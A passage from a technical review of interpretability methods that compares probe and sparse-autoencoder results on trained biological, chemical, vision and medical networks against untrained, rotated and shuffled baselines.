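Setlur and colleagues included descriptions that need no neural network. Short sequence motifs predicted 69 to 78 percent of features better than chance, and position along the chain, such as the first 20 residues, predicted 62 to 79 percent. These descriptions are similar to the baseline missing from InterPLM, but they predict a feature's activity rather than a Swiss-Prot label. Scoring the same motifs directly against the 433 concepts would complete the comparison.

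### Gene sets in single-cell models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) extended feature annotation to scGPT and Geneformer, another network trained on gene activity in single cells. Each input token is a gene, and Geneformer receives the genes in order of activity. Kendiukhov trained autoencoders on every layer, listed the 20 genes that activate each feature most strongly, and checked whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. The sets came from five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation.

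In Geneformer, 52.4 percent of the 82,525 features matched at least one gene set, as did 31.0 percent of scGPT's 24,527. This criterion is much looser than an F1 above 0.5, because a feature needs only a significant overlap with one of many gene sets, and the overlap may cover a small part of the set.

Kendiukhov corrected for multiple tests but ran no random-weight control. The study also compared the autoencoders with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, and almost none of the autoencoder features aligned with its top 50 directions. This shows that the autoencoders find something different in the trained activations, but not how much of it results from training.

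Features from an untrained Geneformer might match annotations more often than expected. In many cells, a large share of the most active genes encode parts of the ribosome. A feature that only responded to the start of the input could therefore have a top-20 list full of ribosomal genes, and the test would label it "translation". The annotation rate is also highest in the first layer, at 58.6 percent, and falls to 45.4 percent by the ninth, as one would expect if much of the match came from the gene embeddings or the input order. Kendiukhov instead interprets the early layers as encoding molecular machinery and the middle ones as more abstract. Randomizing the whole network, and then only the layers above the trained embeddings, would help separate these explanations.

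Interventions give some evidence that Geneformer uses its annotated features. Removing a feature changed predictions for genes in its annotated set more than predictions for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36. In scGPT, the ratio was 0.98, but Kendiukhov had to replace the real activity values with a constant, which may have weakened the effect.

The annotations did not extend to how genes control each other. Kendiukhov used cells in which other researchers had suppressed individual genes, including 48 *transcription factors*, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. Autoencoders trained on cells from more tissues raised this to 5, but these included none of the original 3, so even these few matches may be due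 to chance.

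## Chemical properties in a molecule generator with and without training

A study posted in November 2025 and revised in August 2026 applied nearly all of these controls to one network, the molecule generator SynFlowNet. It compared its probes' results with those from shuffled labels, chemical descriptors that need no network, a harder data split and an untrained copy of the network.

### The generator and its eleven properties

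In *SynFlowNet*, Cretu, Harris and colleagues (2024) built a network that designs molecules a chemist could plausibly make. It starts from a purchasable compound and at each step either stops or applies one of 105 known reactions, most of which add another purchasable compound. The network receives the current molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes, bonds as edges and a list of features for each atom. Training makes it produce higher-reward molecules more often.

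The later study probed a version whose reward was a drug-likeness score called QED, which runs from 0 to 1. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* lists the eight properties that QED combines: molecular weight, lipophilicity (a preference for oily solvents over water), polar surface area, structural alerts, and the numbers of hydrogen-bond donors, hydrogen-bond acceptors, rotatable bonds and aromatic rings. Each property gets a desirability score based on how common its value is among approved drugs. QED is the weighted geometric mean of these scores, so one very undesirable value can make the whole score low.

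The researchers recorded an embedding of 256 numbers for each of 32,054 molecules and fitted linear probes for eleven properties. Four record whether the molecule contains boron, a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine), an aromatic ring or a urea group. The other seven are drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity, flexibility and complexity. Size is molecular weight divided by 500, so only ten of the properties are distinct. "Complexity" is a simple formula that goes down as a molecule gains rings, and the researchers put little weight on it.

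The probes did well. Halogens had an AUROC of 1.000, size had an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness had an R² of 0.59.

### Shuffled labels and chemical descriptors

With random labels, AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. The researchers take this to show that the probes had not memorized their answers, but testing for memorization requires a control task. At this point, one could still have concluded that SynFlowNet had learned to represent drug-likeness.

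The next baseline used no neural network. The chemistry program RDKit computes *descriptors*, such as ring counts, directly from the molecular graph. The researchers combined these with a *fingerprint* called ECFP4, which records which small neighbourhoods of atoms occur in a molecule. They removed any descriptor that defined the target property, such as the halogen count when the probe had to detect halogens.

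The embedding did better than the descriptor baseline on complexity (by 0.036, its largest lead), molecular weight (0.016) and polarity (0.008). The descriptors did better on drug-likeness (by 0.026), lipophilicity (0.073), urea groups (0.077) and flexibility (0.202).

The baseline descriptors achieved this without molecular weight, lipophilicity or polar surface area, although QED, the drug-likeness score, depends on all three. The researchers attribute the baseline's R² of only 0.61 for QED to the score's nonlinear formula, but leaving out these properties may also have lowered the R².

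Fingerprints are also hard to beat on measured properties. Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 24 pretrained networks with an ECFP fingerprint on 25 datasets. They rated only CheMeleon, which was pretrained to predict chemical descriptors, above the fingerprint. Further tests on other datasets did not clearly favor either CheMeleon or the fingerprint.

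After this comparison, one could no longer claim that SynFlowNet's embedding held much chemistry beyond what standard software computes, though the network might still have learned the chemistry that such software does compute.

### Molecules with new scaffolds

The third control changed how the researchers divided the data. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) describes the usual Bemis-Murcko definition of a scaffold as a molecule's rings and the chains that link them, without the side chains. Toluene and chlorobenzene, for example, both have a benzene ring as their scaffold. A *scaffold split* puts all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split, much as protein researchers keep similar sequences together.

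Chemists use scaffold splits because they want predictions for new kinds of molecules. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compared scaffold and random splits with chronological splits, which train on older compounds and test on newer ones. On average, scores on scaffold splits were closer to the chronological scores than scores on random splits were.

SynFlowNet's 32,054 molecules have 18,650 scaffolds. The researchers assigned the largest groups of molecules with the same scaffold to training, so each of the 3,206 test molecules had a scaffold that no other molecule in the collection shared. The embedding's scores barely changed, and the largest drop was 0.057, for flexibility. The descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, so the embedding went from trailing by 0.026 to leading by 0.019. The embedding was now ahead of the descriptors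 on six properties, tied on two and behind on three.

The researchers suggest that fingerprints rely more on remembering scaffolds. Other studies disagree about whether this is typical:

- In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), a scaffold split raised the error of fingerprint-based predictions by 38 percent on one dataset and 83 percent on another, but by only 4 percent for lipophilicity.
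- *WelQrate* (2024), a drug-discovery benchmark, found the opposite of the SynFlowNet result. A model based on expert descriptors held up well on new scaffolds, while more complex graph networks tended to lose their advantage.

A molecule can also be unfamiliar in ways other than having a new scaffold, as Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*.

### The untrained copy

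Finally, the researchers built the same network with random weights, embedded the same molecules and fitted the same probes. Training raised R² most for flexibility, by 0.036, but the untrained network scored slightly higher for size. For drug-likeness, the property that training had rewarded, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it, so training removed about 1 percent of the error left by the untrained network.

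The table shows the result for drug-likeness under each of the four controls and what someone could have claimed using that control alone.

| Control | Embedding | Baseline | Claim still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.586 | chance | The network learned to represent drug-likeness. |
| Descriptors, random split | 0.586 | 0.612 | It learned this, but no better than descriptors capture it. |
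| Descriptors, scaffold split | 0.587 | 0.568 | It learned chemistry that transfers to new scaffolds better than descriptors do. |
| Untrained copy, random split | 0.586 | 0.581 | The architecture and the input account for nearly all of the score. |

The scaffold split is a stricter test than the random split, yet it made the case for learned chemistry look stronger. This is because it tests whether a probe generalizes, not whether training made that generalization possible.

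The study used only one untrained copy, which is too few for a permutation test, and the reported spread of 0.016 comes from varying the data splits, not the random weights. This hardly weakens the conclusion, because a gain of 0.005 is negligible even if it is statistically significant.

A bigger gap is that the researchers never tested the untrained copy on the scaffold split. They expect the same result there, but this needs checking because the benefit of training can depend on the split. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (Kulczykowski and Łabędzki, 2026) used embeddings to predict whether molecules inhibit HIV. With embeddings cut to 32 dimensions, a pretrained network scored only 0.015 AUROC higher than its untrained copy on the validation set (0.769 to 0.754), but 0.108 higher on the test set, which has different scaffolds (0.789 to 0.681). SynFlowNet's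 properties are much simpler functions of the graph than HIV inhibition is, so its untrained copy may well fall less far behind on new scaffolds.

### What these probes cannot see

The researchers say training did have an effect, since the trained generator produces molecules with high rewards and the untrained one can't. They argue that these probes are insensitive to what training changed. Each property is a fixed function of the molecular graph, which the network receives as input. Molecular weight, for instance, is the sum of the weights of the atoms, so random layers need only preserve the number of atoms of each kind.

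The untrained scores for size and halogens were already nearly perfect, so training could hardly improve them. Drug-likeness (QED) had plenty of room to improve but gained very little, probably because the network doesn't need to make the current molecule's QED easy to decode. A separate program computes the reward for the finished molecule, and the network only has to choose reactions that lead to a good one. A better test would be to probe for the next reaction or for the reward that the finished molecule will get.

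When Cretu and colleagues trained a molecule generator to favor similarity to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, its ten best molecules had an average similarity of 0.90. But the weights of the network in the probing study no longer exist, so nobody can check how much training had improved its molecules. This matters because a poorly trained generator would also resemble its untrained copy.

Earlier work supports the researchers' explanation. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) trained several networks to predict an electronic property of molecules from their graphs, then probed them for ten substructures, such as benzene rings and ketones, and for five measures of three-dimensional shape. The table shows the average scores before training, and how much training changed them, for each of the four graph transformers, the type of network that SynFlowNet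 uses.

| Network | Substructures (AUROC), untrained | Change with training | 3D shape (R²), untrained | Change with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 0.975 | −0.010 | −0.279 | +0.696 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | −0.001 | 0.186 | +0.424 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | −0.010 | 0.541 | −0.036 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | +0.030 | 0.083 | +0.506 |

Training made little difference for substructures, except in TokenGT, but it made a large difference for shape in three of the four networks. Shape also depends on the graph, but in a much more complicated way than the presence of a benzene ring does.

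In the SynFlowNet study, small neural-network probes detected 40 functional groups and other motifs with an average AUROC of about 0.95, but this part of the study has no untrained baseline. Given the results above, an untrained copy of the network would probably have scored nearly as high.

Training also matters for properties that chemists have to measure in the laboratory. In the HIV experiment, the full embeddings scored 0.788 with pretraining and 0.665 without it, so pretraining removed 37 percent of the remaining error. A fingerprint alone still did better, at 0.807. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki then tested whether the embedding adds anything to a fingerprint, which is the question behind conditional probing. Adding 32 dimensions of the pretrained embedding to a shorter fingerprint raised its score from 0.803 to 0.830, while adding 32 dimensions of the untrained embedding did not help.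 The pretrained network therefore contributed information that neither the fingerprint nor the architecture supplied.

### Features for single halogens and boron

The SynFlowNet researchers also trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 features on the trained network's embeddings. On average, 64 features are active per molecule. To interpret a feature, they compared 30 molecules that activate it strongly with 30 that don't activate it at all. Of 3,959 tests for particular substructures, 280 showed a significant difference of more than 30 percentage points.

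In one run, separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. All the molecules that strongly activated one of these features contained its halogen, compared with at most 17 percent of those that didn't activate it. Another feature responded to boron, which was present in 90 percent of the molecules that strongly activated it and none of those that didn't activate it. Only 92 molecules in the collection contain boron, so this can't be an accident. But the comparison is weak evidence about recall, because a chlorine feature could produce the same result while missing most of the several thousand molecules that contain chlorine.

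Whether these features depend on training is unknown, because the researchers did not train an autoencoder on the untrained network. Each atom's element is part of the input, just as residue type is for a protein model. In ESM-2, the amino-acid features remained after the weights were shuffled but the domain features did not, so halogen features may well remain too. The same doubt applies to the separate chlorine and fluorine features that Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* They found these features in MolFormer, a network that reads molecules as text, with chlorine written as "Cl" and fluorine as "F".

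Few of SynFlowNet's features reappear when the autoencoder starts from different random weights. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. The random baseline is this high because some of 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions will point roughly the same way by chance. Only 2.7 percent of features, or about 28, had a match above 0.5, which no random pair reached.

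Instability is common in autoencoders, though usually less extreme. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found, using a somewhat different measure, that two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) argues that unstable features often come from a small group of directions that every run finds but divides up differently. A chlorine feature might therefore appear in each SynFlowNet run with a different direction, so searching all five runs for a chlorine feature would be a better test than matching directions.

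The researchers also set single features to zero, reconstructed the embeddings and applied the probes again. In the clearest cases, probe performance fell 8 to 23 times as much for the property linked to the feature as it did on average for the other properties. This shows that the probes rely on those features, but not that SynFlowNet does, because the researchers did not generate new molecules with the edited embeddings. They have released the embeddings from both the trained and the untrained network, so anyone can check whether the halogen and boron features appear without training.

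## Visual concepts in untrained and rotated networks

A photograph's colours are part of the network's input, as red, green and blue values for each pixel, much as the element of each atom is part of the input for a molecule. Whether the photograph contains a lamp depends on the arrangement of thousands of pixels. Colours should therefore be easy to decode from an untrained network and lamps difficult, and most of the evidence supports this. But researchers have measured visual concepts in two ways, by training probes on whole layers and by matching concepts to single units, and these methods need different baselines.

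### Colour, shape and texture before training

The random layers that cut the error from 8 to 2 percent were tested on handwritten digits, an easy task. For photographs, Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a pretrained 50-layer network, for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images. The probes' error fell almost steadily from 99 percent on the raw input to 31 percent after the last block. But the input baseline is very easy to beat. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 2,048 numbers after the last block but only three for the input, the average amounts of red, green and blue.

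Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a cleaner comparison. They generated the images themselves, so they could decide which properties each image had and which of them mattered for the network's task. They used two datasets:

- Navon images show a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. With 26 letters in each role and five positions, there are 3,250 images.
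- Trifeature images show one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. The shape's position and angle are random.

The researchers used ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They trained copies of each to name one property and ignore the rest, and tested them on combinations of properties absent from training. They then fitted linear probes for every property to the upper layers of both trained and untrained networks. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the untrained networks.

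| Property | Chance | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | ResNet-50, before final pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (Trifeature) | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape and texture (Navon) | 4.3% | over 60% | about 25% |

A perfect score for colour is therefore not evidence that the network learned colour during training. For the letters, a probe on a trained AlexNet could beat chance by at most 96 points and the untrained AlexNet by less than 40.

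Size does not explain the difference between the two architectures, since ResNet-50 has about 100,000 activations before its final pooling step and AlexNet's last convolutional layer has about 9,000 after pooling. Perhaps the many random layers of ResNet-50 scramble the letters more. In AlexNet, accuracy also fell from one fully connected layer to the next. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed those layers to suit the small number of classes, to 95 units for Navon and 29 for Trifeature, so part of that fall may be due to the small number of units.

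### What training strengthens and what it weakens

Training a network to name a property made that property more decodable, unless its decodability was already perfect. The other properties became less decodable, though they stayed above chance. For example, a colour-trained AlexNet had less decodable information about shape than its untrained copy. Comparing its shape score only with chance would make it seem that the network had learned shape as a by-product of learning colour.

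Training can make a property harder to decode even when that property is useful. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour match perfectly, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either property gave the right answer. After training, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to decode from two of its layers than before training. When shape and texture matched perfectly, the network represented shape better than texture. In both cases, the better-represented property was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network.

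They also varied how often a second property agreed with the one that determined the answer. More frequent agreement made the second property more informative, but its decodability stayed at or below the untrained level over most of the range and rose slightly above it only when the two agreed 90 percent of the time.

An untrained network's scores can therefore serve both as a baseline to subtract and as a rough forecast of which concepts training will favour. In a domain vocabulary, a concept with a low untrained score may stay hard to decode after training, even if it would help with the task, because the network can rely on an easier concept that occurs with it.

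A smaller experiment used networks with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy property, which a linear function can compute, and the other half carried a hard one, which requires an XOR. The network relied on the easy property even when it matched the correct answer only 80 percent of the time and the hard one matched it 90 percent of the time. Probes could decode the hard property reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The probes were trained on the last hidden layer, which had just 64 units. Random layers can make an XOR linearly decodable, as in the bishop example, but a layer that narrow does not do so for every XOR.

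Hermann and Lampinen also measured whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. The average correlation was 0.62 between two AlexNets or ResNets trained on shape, and also 0.62 between two untrained networks, so the score alone is not evidence that the trained networks had learned the same thing. Two networks trained on texture had a correlation of only 0.41. Networks trained on one property resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another property. In the 2026 comparison of 162 vision models, by contrast, trained models shared structure that untrained ones lacked. Those models were trained on natural images, where different tasks require much of the same knowledge, whereas colour and shape were unrelated in Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images.

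### Matching single units to Broden labels

Each unit in a convolutional layer applies one filter across the whole image and produces a map of activations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well each map picks out a concept that people have a word for.

Their vocabulary comes from Broden, which merges five labelled image collections into 63,305 images with 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. For most concepts, annotators marked the exact pixels. Scenes and textures apply to whole images, and software gave every pixel one of the 11 colour names. The procedure for a unit k and a concept c has five steps:

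1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the unit's mask, Mₖ.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled c, written L_c, over all images that have labels of the same category:

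   IoU = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|

5. If this intersection over union is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for c. A unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the best one.

A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Counting matched units instead can mislead, because several units may match the same concept. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* list results for two layers of the same size. The second layer has only 11 more matched units but more than twice as many concepts. In the first, ten units match grass and nine match sky.

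In AlexNet, the early layers mostly matched colours and textures, and object and part detectors became common in the fifth convolutional layer, conv5. Networks trained to recognize places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a kitchen or a street contains many objects to detect. Deeper architectures also had more unique detectors. ResNet-152 had the most and AlexNet the fewest.

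### What an untrained unit could match

Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights but never discuss it in the text. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), does not discuss it either. The definition of the score and the results from early in training still allow a fair estimate of what such a network can match.

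Start with a unit whose activity has nothing to do with the concept. If the concept covers a share p of the pixels, the unit's expected score is

0.005p / (p + 0.005 − 0.005p)

This is never more than 0.005, so the cutoff of 0.04 is at least eight times what an unrelated unit would get.

The same arithmetic limits the score. If a unit is active on 0.5 percent of pixels and all its activity falls inside a concept that covers a larger fraction p of them, its score is 0.005/p. Such a unit cannot reach 0.04 on a concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels. The 11 colours divide all the pixels among them and cover 9 percent each on average, so probably no unit can reach 0.04 on the most common colours.

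The choice of threshold affects the baseline because an untrained network represents colours better than other concepts. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, more units matched colours and textures. At a loose threshold, "brown" was the best match for both a unit that responds to horses and one that responds to paintings. They chose the strict threshold to reveal what is specific about a unit, which is a sensible aim, but it also excludes many of the matches that would have raised the untrained network's score.

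Textures are the most likely exception. About a tenth of Broden's images have texture labels, and many of these show one strong pattern from edge to edge. If a random filter responded only to texture-labeled images, without preferring any particular texture, it would be active on about 5 percent of their pixels. Its expected score for each of the 47 textures would then be about 0.015, and a modest preference for one texture would raise its score for that texture above 0.04.

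Networks trained without labels, for instance to reorder shuffled pieces of an image, also had many texture detectors and few object detectors. MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the results for one such network, in which nine units match the texture "veined". A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. The kind of training affects which concepts the units match, but texture matches seem to depend on it the least.

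Snapshots taken during training are the best substitute for a count of object and part detectors in the untrained network. Zhou and colleagues dissected snapshots of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 training steps, or 2.6 million images, which is roughly one pass through the training set. A few appeared earlier, such as a unit that matched snowy mountains by step 2,446. The untrained network must therefore have had very few object or part detectors, and nearly all of those in the finished network depend on training. We can't conclude the same about texture detectors without an untrained count, so researchers should subtract that count separately for each category instead of from the total.

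### Rotating a trained layer

Training may create object detectors by arranging a layer so that almost any direction in it matches some concept, or by aligning concepts with individual units. In the first case, units would match concepts no better than other directions do. Bau and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by rotating conv5 of an AlexNet trained on places.

The rotation baseline multiplies the layer's activations z at every location by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights of about 1/16 in magnitude. A lamp detector therefore contributes a little to every new unit, where it is mixed with signals from the 255 other old units. Linear probes score the same as before, and multiplying by the inverse of Q before the next layer undoes the rotation.

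The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on places and on ImageNet, and the count fell in both. To check that a network can learn from a rotated layer, they froze an AlexNet up to conv5 and retrained the layers above it from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9 percent without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it.

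Random directions in a trained layer would yield about a fifth as many detectors, and the rest depend on the alignment between concepts and units. Training may not have produced all of that alignment. If an untrained layer's weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, rotating its weighted sums produces another untrained layer, much as shuffling the board's cells did for an untrained Hex network, so the number of detectors should stay about the same. But this holds only before the ReLU, which makes every activation zero or positive and so makes the units differ from other directions even with random weights. Rotating the untrained AlexNet after its ReLU would show how much this difference contributes to the 80 percent of detectors that depend on alignment.

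Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, can have a similar effect to a rotation. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Anyone who counted detectors would conclude that this network represented fewer concepts, though a probe might find all of them.

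Unlike a probe score, a claim about single units therefore needs both comparisons. The untrained network shows whether the matches require training, and the rotated one shows whether the units match concepts better than other directions in the same layer do.

The rotated layer also shows that interpreting a unit by the images that activate it most, as researchers often do, can mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that one mixture of 256 units in this layer had top images that looked like a consistent set of heads. Over the whole dataset, however, the mixture scored lower as a head detector than the best single unit.

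Random combinations of units usually identify concepts less accurately than single units do, but the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) notes that learned weighted combinations identify them more accurately. *Network Dissection* counts only single units, so a low count of unique detectors is not evidence that a layer lacks the concepts.

### How weak the matches are

The cutoff of 0.04 is very low compared with those in other fields. Intersection over union (IoU) converts to F1 by the formula F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.08. Simon and Zou used an F1 cutoff of 0.5 for protein features, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.33. None of the 30 example units on the project page of Bau and colleagues would pass that cutoff. Their IoUs range from 0.058 to 0.293, with a median of 0.14, even though they were chosen to illustrate good matches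 in three modern architectures.

Calling a unit with a score of 0.14 a "dog detector" can suggest more than the evidence supports. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places, a unit that had matched dogs, mainly white ones, ended up matching waterfalls. In all, 117 of the 256 units changed labels. Zhou and colleagues compared each changed unit's old and new concepts and judged that 47 pairs had similar shapes, 31 similar textures and 18 similar colours. So 82 percent of the changed units still responded to much the same visual appearance. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the same three properties from untrained networks.

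Part of the weakness comes from the scoring. Because a unit's mask covers only 0.5 percent of all pixels, a unit that responds only to cars will get a low score if cars cover much more than that. A unit that covers more of each car but also responds to buses can get the same score. Zhou and colleagues mention other causes. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools gets a low score for "chair", and enlarging the activation maps can shift a mask by a few pixels.

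Human raters also mostly agreed with the labels. They looked at 15 image patches for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Among the 194 conv5 units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of those written by other people. They accepted 75 percent of the object labels but only 39 percent of the texture labels.

A weak match can still be far from accidental, which is the best answer to the criticism. Even a score of 0.04 is at least eight times what an unrelated unit would get, an untrained network has almost no object detectors, and rotating the layer removes most detectors. This evidence supports the claim that training gave individual units a preference for certain objects, but not the stronger claim that a unit represents only its concept. For texture detectors, even the weaker claim is doubtful, since an untrained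 network may have many of them and people often reject their labels.

### Concept activation vectors and random concepts

Broden's concepts are everyday ones, but doctors who use image networks use more specialized ones and rarely have images with every pixel labelled. *Concept activation vectors* (CAVs) need only a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images that don't. As with a linear probe, the researcher fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from a layer's activations, then takes the direction v that points towards the concept as the CAV.

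TCAV, a method built on CAVs, tests whether the concept affects the network's answer. For each image of a class, such as melanoma, the researcher computes whether moving the activations slightly along v would raise the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. To check whether the score is meaningful, the researcher fits many CAVs for the same concept, each with a different set of random images, and also fits CAVs that separate one random set from another. The concept passes if its scores are consistent and differ from those of the random CAVs.

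This control randomizes the concept but not the network. It guards against reading meaning into an arbitrary direction, but an untrained network can pass it. At the last hidden layer, the score for a class is w·z + b. Moving along the CAV v changes that score by w·v for every image, so the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. In an untrained network, w is random, but a concept that is easy to decode, such as a colour, will give nearly the same v in every run. The product w·v will then usually keep the same sign, and the concept will score 0 every time or 1 every time. CAVs for random concepts point in varying directions, so their scores will average about one half. The test will therefore find that the colour red has a significant effect on the class score, even though the network is untrained.

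That result is correct in a sense, since adding red would change the random network's output, but it has nothing to do with learning. A researcher who wants to claim that a network learned to use a concept should also run TCAV on untrained copies and compare the effect sizes.

### Skin lesions and brain scans

Unlike chess or protein researchers, medical researchers often probe a network to learn whether it relies on something it should ignore, such as a ruler in the photograph or the patient's sex. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes and CAVs can detect such reliance.

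Researchers pasted a microscope-lens artifact into some of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They trained a series of networks on versions of the collection with the artifact in up to 90 percent of melanomas, and one network on images without it. This clean network serves as a baseline only for the artifact concept, because it had learned a great deal about skin lesions but had seen no images linking the artifact to melanoma.

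They then tested the clean network on images in which the artifact was correlated with melanoma, at levels from 0.30 to 0.94. To compare methods, they expressed each concept's score as a share of the total over 18 concepts, so an equal share would be 5.6 percent. The linear probe's score for the artifact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 percent. The CAV scores were high throughout and varied without a clear pattern. A second artifact, a timestamp absent from every network's training data, also got substantial scores when it coincided with the microscope in the test images.

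The probes were right that the artifact was decodable. It was visible in the image, the clean network's early layers carried it forward, and that network's later layers responded to melanoma, which coincided with the artifact. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network relied on the artifact. A comparison with the clean network, unlike one with chance, would have prevented that mistake.

Rane and colleagues propose an alternative, ICON, which calculates how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains, rather than predicting concepts from the activations. ICON finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly, removes them and repeats the search. It then divides the variance that each combination explains among the concepts. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variance to the one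 with the larger weight. The true diagnosis is included as one of the concepts, and the variance that none of them explains appears as a remainder.

With ICON, the artifact's share in the clean network's last two layers stayed below 1 percent for every set of test images. In the networks trained with the artifact, its share of the final output rose to 43 percent as the artifact became more common. The rule for shared variance is a convention, and it can understate the share of a concept the network uses if that concept overlaps with a stronger one.

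The method's results on brain scans suggest another useful baseline, which is to probe people's actual ages. A network that estimated age from MRI scans was off by 2.9 years on average. In probes of its output, employment status was the most decodable concept after age, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the output is only an estimated age, which a probe can use to guess who has retired. A probe given people's actual ages could do the same. ICON gave employment status essentially no share, and a statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate after controlling for age and the other leading concepts.

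A second network classified people as binge drinkers or not with an accuracy of 60.0 percent, where chance is 50. ICON identified sex as the main concept in its output, while probes also identified body mass index and past addiction. As a baseline, Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, a loss of about two thirds of the network's advantage over chance. Some of the loss could come from the smaller training set, but the result fits the explanation that the original network had mostly learned to recognize sex.

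These checks concern what a network uses, and comparing it with an untrained copy would help show what it learned. Early in the age network's training, the concepts explained little of the variation in its activations, and most of what they did explain was the position of the scanner. Age became the main contributor later. Scanner position affects where the brain appears in the image, so even random layers would probably preserve it, and a probe could decode it from a network that had learned nothing about brains.

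Researchers can create a clean network for an artifact by leaving the artifact out of the training images. They can't do that with diagnostic signs, such as the irregular border of a mole, because those signs are part of the disease the network has to recognize. For these signs, an untrained copy of the network is the most practical way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the image and the architecture.

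## Sparse autoencoders on random networks and with random directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself trained, so researchers can randomize either the network or the SAE. They can train an ordinary SAE on a random network to test whether the SAE's features depend on what the network learned, or give an SAE random directions in a trained network to test whether the features depend on what the SAE learned.

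The results of these experiments mean different things. Even a random direction in a trained network captures some of what the network learned. If an SAE with random directions matches expert concepts as well as a fully trained SAE, the learned dictionary was unnecessary, but the network's training may still have been essential.

### Describing the features of random language models

Most SAEs for language models have no domain vocabulary to match their features against, so researchers have another language model describe each feature and then test the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description from passages that activate the feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in passages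 activate the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgements, for 100 features per SAE.

Besides the trained models, the researchers used four altered versions:

- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a trained model that receives fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word has a different vector every time it occurs

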